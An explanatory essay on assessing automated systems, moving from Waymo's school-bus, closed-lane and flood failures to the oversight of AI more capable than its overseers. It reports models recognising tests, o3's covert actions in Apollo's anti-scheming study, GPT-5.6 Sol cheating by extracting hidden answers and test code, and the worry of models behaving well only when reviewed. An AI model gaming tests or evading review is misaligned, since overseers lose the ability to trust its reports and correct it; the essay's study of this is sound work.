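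The distinction also affects how an operator finds failures. When a car detects deep water and drives on, its log should contain both facts, and engineers can search the fleet's logs for every similar case. A car that does not recognise a closed ramp cannot log the closure, so engineers need evidence from elsewhere, such as the highway agency's list of planned closures, to compare with the routes the cars took. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so engineers should have been able to do this there.

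In April, before it had a software fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. The April limits, which were meant only for faster roads, had evidently not kept the cars out of all floodwater.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

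People also pass stopped school buses, drive around cones and drive into floodwater they have seen. If people would make these mistakes in the same situations, the errors are human-like, and the question is how often human and automated drivers each make them.

Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the December recall. The filing gives neither that rate nor the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars had met, and without both, the 19 passes in Austin are hard to interpret. Suppose human drivers pass 1 in 200 of the stopped buses they meet. Then 19 passes would be less than half the human rate if Waymo's cars had met 10,000 stopped buses (0.19%), but nearly four times the human rate if they had met only 1,000 (1.9%). A national total of illegal passes by people would not be enough for a comparison either, because people drive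 so many more miles. Closed lanes present the same problem, because nobody has published how many of them Waymo's cars passed correctly.

Even equal error rates would not make the errors human-like. A person who passes a school bus may be impatient, distracted or unaware of the law. The Waymo car stopped and then drove on to get out of the bus's way, a strange reason to pass a bus that is letting children off. Fines and other safeguards that work on impatient people don't deter a car that drives on for this reason, although they may motivate the company that owns it.

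Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, describes a Waymo car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. It adds that other drivers at the scene also failed to stop. If this account is accurate, a person made the decisive mistake, and the other drivers made much the same one.

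The police traffic break is a better candidate for an alien error, because the Waymo car lacked a response that most human drivers seem to have. Hogan recalls that he did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California, but he saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. One driver's memory is weak evidence, but a single officer could hardly control several lanes this way unless most drivers reacted as Hogan did.

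Road crews also rely on drivers to respond as humans do. According to Infobae, transport unions and road workers' associations warn that eye contact with a driver often prevents accidents near a crew. A worker who steps towards a car to wave it away assumes that somebody inside will understand. An error can therefore be more dangerous because a human driver would not make it, but whether that is true here depends on how the cars respond to workers, which an assessor can test directly.

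### Why harmless failures leave the crash rate unchanged

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. When a car drives through a closed lane and hits nothing, it adds miles but no crashes, so the rate goes down very slightly. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so driving through a closed freeway lane does not change its rate at all.

Injury figures can also leave out minor crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report of a collision in Austin in May 2026 that closely resembles the one with the hidden police officer. The Waymo car was moving at 8 mph, and the report lists only property damage. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and the child's minor injuries were counted. NHTSA is investigating that crash, which an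 attentive human driver might or might not have avoided. Injury rates therefore include crashes in which the car may have done nothing wrong and omit serious mistakes that injured nobody.

Waymo reports no collisions in the eleven closed-lane events of October and November, but that record is weak evidence of how dangerous such events are. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an event causes a collision is about 24%. The true upper bound is higher because cars that enter the same empty construction zone do not provide independent evidence.

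If one of these cars had instead killed a road worker, and Waymo's comparison had included the crash, the company would have had 4 serious crashes where people would have had 58. Its advantage would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The overall rate is a good measure of how much harm the fleet does but a poor way to detect a particular hazard. To monitor construction zones, an operator has to count entries into closed lanes and divide by the number of closed lanes the cars encountered.

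"Harmless" is also a narrow description of these events. A passenger whose car drove into a construction zone in May while police pursued it told CBS News that he had expected to die, an experience that Waymo's crash statistics do not measure.

### The same mistake in many cars

The seven cars of 18 May ran the same software. If 100 human drivers pass a closed lane one night and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it, one will do so on average, and the chance that seven or more will is about 1 in 14,000. If 100 driverless cars pass instead, and 1% of cone layouts confuse their software, the average is still one car a night, but no car enters on 99 nights out of 100 and all 100 enter on the remaining night.

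Real fleets fall between these extremes because cars arrive at different angles and in different traffic. Human drivers' errors are not fully independent either, since a driver who follows another through a gap in the cones may repeat the mistake. But seven entries in one day strongly suggest a shared cause. At that rate, a road crew could face several cars before anyone has worked out why the first one entered.

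Other shared causes can affect an entire city. In a California Public Utilities Commission filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by its cars at the height of a power cut in San Francisco. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Not all the stops happened at intersections, but taxi drivers who met dark traffic lights would not all have hesitated for the same reason.

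Shared software does make patterns easier to see, since seven similar events in a day attract attention that one might not. It also lets the operator correct every car at once. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks after it found the school-bus fault, faster than anyone could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers. But an update can also introduce a fault into every car, which is how the school-bus problem began.

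To use these advantages, the operator has to respond to the first failure before the second occurs. If the first car to enter a closed lane triggered an alert, staff could mark the lane as closed on the map that all the cars use, and the next car would avoid it even if its software still could not interpret the cones. This works only if somebody notices the first entry within minutes. The filing does not give the intervals between the seven cars, so a faster alert may or may not have stopped any of them.

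### Whether the monitoring worked

Waymo can point to much evidence that its monitoring worked. It found the first school-bus event itself and traced the cause within weeks. It restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and took further action the day after the seven cars entered the closed lanes. None of the closed-lane events this autumn injured anyone, and the company's overall record remained far better than the benchmark. A company spokesperson called the freeway events "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Regulators could remove the cars from freeways without taking them off streets where they had a strong record.

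The less favourable reading is that monitoring worked only after repeated exposure and at least two failed fixes. Children in Austin and road crews in California, who had not agreed to take part, faced the risk while Waymo learned. "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with six entries in April, seven in May and eleven in the autumn. The collision with the hidden police officer happened in May, but AutoSpies reports that the updates to correct it began only in mid-September. Outsiders also did some of the monitoring. A school district counted the bus passes, and a widely shared video showed the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol.

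Waymo recorded many harmless failures and usually restricted its cars quickly once it saw a pattern, but it was much less successful at checking that a fix or restriction had worked. Waymo said in its filing that engineers successfully validated the school-bus update before release, yet most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened afterwards. Three days after Waymo imposed freeway limits on 6 November, another three cars entered closed lanes.

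Low crash rates do not excuse this weakness, because a fleet can save lives overall while exposing one group of people to a danger that its operator knows about and could reduce by avoiding certain roads. The weakness also does not show that the cars drive worse than people do on ordinary streets. California banned the cars only from freeways, which is consistent with both points.

An assessor can prevent some of these problems by deciding, before the first failure, what conditions must be met to lift a restriction. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 closed lanes a month and enters 8 of them, a rate of 0.8%. If engineers install a fix that does nothing, the fleet still has a 45% chance of entering none of the next 100, which it would encounter in about three days. Three days without a failure would therefore be poor evidence that the fix worked. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had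 fallen below 0.1%, the fleet would have to encounter 3,000 closed lanes without entering any, which would take three months.

The cars can collect this evidence with a driver on board. Waymo has said it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for the cones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that these tests may take place outside California. An operator could also stage closures on a test track, as the railway could stage lorries at the crossing, and replay recordings of earlier failures through each new version of the software. These methods would produce cases faster than ordinary driving and put fewer road workers at risk.

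Monitoring helps most when a system fails harmlessly several times before it fails badly. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes without hitting anyone, which gave the company and the regulators time to act. At the railway crossing, a train might hit the first lorry that the system overlooks. The railway could run the system alongside staff for a year and compare their answers, to find the first misses before they cause an accident. If it cannot, it has to rely much more on evidence gathered before the system went into use.

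## Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

Running the crossing system alongside staff works because someone can check the picture afterwards to see whether a lorry was on the track. The system may be better than the staff on average, but people still know the right answer in nearly every case. When a system does work beyond its overseers' abilities, they may be unable to tell whether that work is right. For example, a language model (a system trained to produce text) might write a proof that no mathematician can follow or a program too large for anyone to read.

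The human-likeness standard is of little help on tasks that no person can do, because there are no human errors to compare with the system's. Xu and colleagues met the same problem in 2026 and left out pictures so distorted that people could only guess. The reliability standard doesn't require human errors, but most of its parts require known answers. Nobody can calculate an error rate or check calibration without them, and handing a case to a person helps only if that person can judge it better than the system did.

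### Measuring performance without an answer key

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors first do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools, then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

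A 50% horizon is a poor measure of the reliability an assessor needs. Suppose, as a simplification, that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, 99% of the time on ten-minute tasks, and 99.99% of the time on tasks of about six seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks repeatedly. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

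METR has too few long tasks, and in May 2026 it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Even if a model completed all five, its true failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Six attempts at each task would add little, because the evidence would still cover only five tasks.

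METR had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, still had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

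Evidence of reliability takes more work to gather for longer tasks. To show by the rule of three that a model fails on at most 1% of month-long tasks, METR would need 300 such tasks without a failure. Timing an expert on each task once would take 25 years of work.

A computer can score an answer without anyone doing the task, but only if someone has defined success precisely enough. Lee points out that much real work has no such definition, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. An error rate from automatically scored tasks may therefore understate how often a system fails at the work an assessor cares about.

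METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

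Those two tasks have no automatic scorer, so the experts' ratings are treated as the correct answers. That works while the experts are better at the task than the models. If a model designed better evaluations than METR's staff could, the staff's ratings would become a poor guide to its ability, and a low rating might reflect the staff's mistake.

### Systems that can recognise a test

An image classifier gives a picture the same answer whether it comes from a test set or from the crossing. The rule of three depends on this, because it treats a test as a sample of what the system will do in use. Software can break that assumption. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a program that recognised emissions tests and kept pollution within the limits only during them.

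Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise emissions tests. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since the instructions or an unusually convenient situation can reveal one. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Some models mention that they might be in a test in the reasoning they write before answering.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions.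 They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes no covert action in 300 tests, so the upper bound on its rate of covert action is 1%. If it recognised 270 of them as tests, and it acts differently when it recognises a test, only the other 30 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound is about 10%. If it recognised all 300, they provide no bound. The assessor can't work out how many tests the model recognised just by counting how often it mentions being tested, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

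A model can also spoil a test by finding the answers. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work with code that revealed the hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

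The network that found lorries by faint bands in the camera's pictures also passed its tests for the wrong reason, but it relied on a pattern it had learned in training, so testing it with a new camera would have exposed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for weaknesses in the test while taking it, and a model that does this can look for weaknesses in a new test too.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was obvious, since more serious misbehaviour would probably be noticed too. It also warned that it might worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose an assessor thinks it 90% likely that a new model has stopped cheating and 10% likely that it now cheats undetectably. She would see a clean record in either case, so no number of clean tests would change her estimates. At the crossing, by contrast, each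 obstacle the system detects is some evidence that it will detect the next.

METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate these questions. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version of the model with some restrictions removed, under an agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve METR's post. Outsiders would need similar access to repeat this evaluation, whereas they can check Waymo's crash comparison by downloading public reports.

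Monitoring a model in use avoids part of the problem, because the assessor can draw cases from real work instead of inventing them. She still has to prevent the model from detecting which tasks she will examine, and she needs a way to judge its work on them.

### AI judges and shared errors

If people cannot judge a model's work, another AI model might be able to. Developers already use language models to mark other models' answers and to write training examples for them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) calls both uses "AI oversight". A judge adds no safety if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

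Goel and colleagues measure shared mistakes with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which extends error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Two models that choose different wrong options no longer count as agreeing. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its top choice. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

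CAPA combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as κ. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities. Expected agreement is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions, give their chosen option a probability of 1, and get 70 right. Both are right on 58 questions and both are wrong on 18, choosing the same wrong option on 12 of those. Observed agreement is 0.58 + 0.12 = 0.70. Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 for the wrong ones, or 0.52. CAPA is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38. If the models had chosen different wrong options on all 18 questions, CAPA would be about 0.13, but error consistency would be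 0.43 in both cases.

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves, using 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. Models that resembled a judge received higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice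 versions and the Llama model 51%.

Their second experiment is more encouraging for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a small model trained for a task to label examples, then trained a larger model on those labels. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than its small supervisor's 79.2%.

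The gains were largest where the two models had initially made different mistakes. This relationship weakened but did not disappear after the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy. Some of the supervisor's knowledge also reached the student. On questions the supervisor got right but the larger model got wrong even when trained on correct labels, the student was right 42.2% of the time.

Both experiments support choosing a supervisor whose errors differ from those of the system it supervises, but such supervisors may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

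If a model and its judge are each wrong 10% of the time, the earlier formula for joint misses gives 100 shared mistakes in every 10,000 answers when their errors are independent and 460 when the correlation between their errors is 0.4.

These results come from testing models available by early 2025 on multiple-choice questions, and they do not prove that similarity causes lenient marking. To settle that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse, and nobody knows how to do this. An assessor can still ask how similar a proposed judge is to the system it will check.

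Overseers can judge a system's answers more safely when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. The reliability standard applies in full to such tasks, however capable the system is.

Goel and colleagues also recommend checking AI judges for consistency. If a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by June and a 20% chance by December of the same year, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If 60 of 1,000 such pairs conflict, at least 60 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 3%. But the assessor needs an upper limit on the error rate, and this method gives only a lower one, because a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other passes every check.

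### The translation problem

A more direct method would be to ask the system what it has detected. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's cameras will show and operates the defences, while people judge its work by watching the cameras. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of a camera. The people watching would still see a diamond, but the system may represent the theft internally, because it has to follow the thief's actions to predict the images.

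Developers could train another program, called a reporter, to read this internal representation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different kinds of reporter could answer correctly in those cases. One, a translator, converts the system's representation into human terms, while the other, a simulator, predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer.

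| What happened | What people believe | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | In place | In place | In place |
| A thief took it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and left a picture | In place | Gone | In place |

The two reporters give different answers only in the third case, which people would label wrongly. If people were fooled in 30 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator would match every label and the translator only 99.7% of them, so training would favour the simulator.

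Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies. Developers could give people AI assistants that help them notice the picture, but a reporter could simulate a person with an assistant and would still fail wherever that person was fooled. Developers could also prefer the simpler reporter, but translation may be more complicated than simulation if the system's concepts are very different from human ones. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case and do not find one. A less pessimistic reader can reply that the worst case may never occur, since a system that has learned from human text and images may represent diamonds much as people do.

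Vision systems rarely raise this problem as sharply as language models do. When the Waymo car drove into floodwater, engineers could see in its records that it had detected the water, because they had already defined deep water as something for the car to detect. Nobody has connected most of a language model's internal representation to human terms.

### Whether capable models develop the same concepts

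Translation would be easier if capable systems all developed much the same concepts, whatever their design. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises their reasoning that images, texts and sounds are partial records of a single world, so models that become better at handling any of them should approach the same representation of it. In support, Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agreed more about which items were similar, even when some models had learned from images and others from text.

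One way to measure such agreement is to list the ten photographs that each of two models places closest to a photograph of, say, a spaniel. If six photographs are on both lists, the neighbour overlap is 0.6. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of photographs, including how far apart each model places spaniels and lorries.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that two artefacts distort these scores. First, large models use more numbers in their representations, which can make the representations look more alike by chance. Second, researchers compare many layers of one network with many layers of another and report the best match. With 30 layers in each network, the best match is the highest of 900 scores, which would be fairly high even for unrelated networks. To correct for both, they estimated how high the scores would be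 by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that they did this by shuffling the data so that the items no longer matched.

After this correction, global agreement no longer clearly rose with model size, but neighbour overlap still did. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not clearly more alike in the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since global convergence would imply local convergence but not the reverse.

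In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of that result, showing that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction handles the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that high similarity may partly reflect chance correlations and does not establish that two models represent the same thing. It suggests looking at how a model uses a representation in a task.

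Local agreement offers limited help with the translation problem. A system that places photographs of the real diamond next to photographs of the picture left by the thief may agree with people about every neighbour and still not separate the two cases in a way they could use. Most of this evidence also compares models with one another, and models could converge on concepts that people lack. In the experiments with distorted pictures, no vision model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

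Goel and colleagues studied mistakes shared among models partly because they wondered whether converging representations would lead to them. If so, the convergence that helps people translate one model's concepts into another's would also make each model a worse judge of the others.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If a system uses a concept that people lack, people may be able to learn it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

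This is direct evidence that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge. But four players are a small sample, and practice at unusual positions might help even without any new concept. A comparison with grandmasters who spent the same time on other difficult positions would show how much the concepts contributed. Chess also suits the method because its rules are fixed and a much stronger player's moves could serve as the correct answers. In a field where nobody knows whether the system is right, improvement would be harder to define, and people could learn a mistaken concept from the system as easily as a sound one.

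Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A useful new word would be general enough for many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

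Length and variety are concepts that people already have, so the demonstration is mainly about people giving instructions to a machine. An overseer needs information to pass from the machine to people. If the crossing system grouped lorries with large metal sheds because both produced faint bands in the picture, a word for that group would help staff predict the system's misses. Somebody would still have to discover the group and check that the word described it correctly. Staff at the crossing can check the word by predicting which new pictures the system will put in the group, then comparing their predictions with the results.

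People can therefore understand some of a system's unfamiliar concepts even if it does not think as they do. But chess has thousands of strong players who could spend time learning such concepts, and a single new system may use far more of them than its overseers have time to study.

### Simple defeats of superhuman Go programs

Superhuman performance can coexist with elementary failures. Programs such as KataGo play the board game Go far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opposing program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Most famously, it surrounded a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to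 save them.

The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts also learned it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. A shared blind spot like this one makes one AI model a doubtful check on another, but the people in this case could see the danger to the ring.

Elo ratings did not reveal the problem. On the usual scale, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should lose about 1 game in 100, but that prediction assumes the opponent plays like those who produced the ratings. None of those opponents had tried to build rings around stones, and the millions of positions tested did not include this kind.

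Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the core weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea.

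Ordinary opponents would seldom discover the ring strategy, so a defender of the reliability standard could reasonably treat it as sabotage, like hiding a lorry under a painted tarpaulin. That defence is weaker for an AI judge. When developers train a model to earn high marks from a judge, the training searches for whatever the judge rewards, much as Wang and colleagues' program searched for whatever beat KataGo. A judge that is right on 99.9% of ordinary answers may be wrong on most of the answers this training finds. An assessor should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on answers from models trained against it, and have people examine the answers with surprisingly high marks.

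### Strange answers that people cannot check

In the crossing example, an alien error could count against a system because the error was worse in itself, because it was evidence about untested cases, or because it made the system hard to work with. The first reason does not get stronger as the system becomes more capable. If a bridge designed by an AI system collapses, the harm is the same whether the design fault is bizarre or familiar.

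The second claim becomes stronger. An examiner can assume that a person who plays Go at championship level will notice when a large group of stones is in danger, but KataGo's defeats show that this assumption doesn't hold for programs. After seeing a system make one elementary mistake, an overseer should be much less willing to trust it on problems she can't check just because it solved harder-looking problems that she could check.

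But requiring human-like errors would not restore that inference, and it could make matters worse. In the vault, the simulator makes the same errors as people because it reports what they would believe. The translator's answers differ from people's whenever people are fooled. An assessor who chose between the two reporters by how closely their apparent errors matched human errors would choose the simulator, which fails to report the theft.

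The third claim changes in a different way, because errors become harder to recognize. At the crossing, staff who looked at an alien error could usually see at once that it was wrong. With a more capable system, a strange answer may be a blunder or an insight beyond its overseers. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier program by AlphaZero's developer, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. Suppose that 90 of 100 surprising recommendations are improvements and 10 are serious errors. An overseer could reject them all and lose the improvements, or accept them all and suffer the errors. Looking more carefully does not help her if she lacks the knowledge to tell them apart.

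The comparison with vision therefore fails when people can no longer supply the right answer, or when a system's behaviour depends on whether someone is checking. A vision system misses objects in fog and lorries in daylight whether or not an assessor will review the picture, so a random sample of pictures represents the rest. A model that had learned to detect when it was being reviewed could behave well in every sample and badly elsewhere, and a larger sample would not reveal this.

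Handover also needs a different fallback. The railway can pass a doubtful picture to a member of staff, but it can also hold the train, which is safe whether or not staff can interpret the picture. Holding the train is the option that carries over to more capable systems. An operator can run a program on a copy of the data, cut it off from outside networks, or allow only reversible changes, all without knowing whether the program is correct. These precautions limit the harm from both human-like and alien errors, provided that the system cannot find a way around them. For an irreversible decision, such as giving a patient an untried drug, the operator would still need independent evidence that the answer was right.
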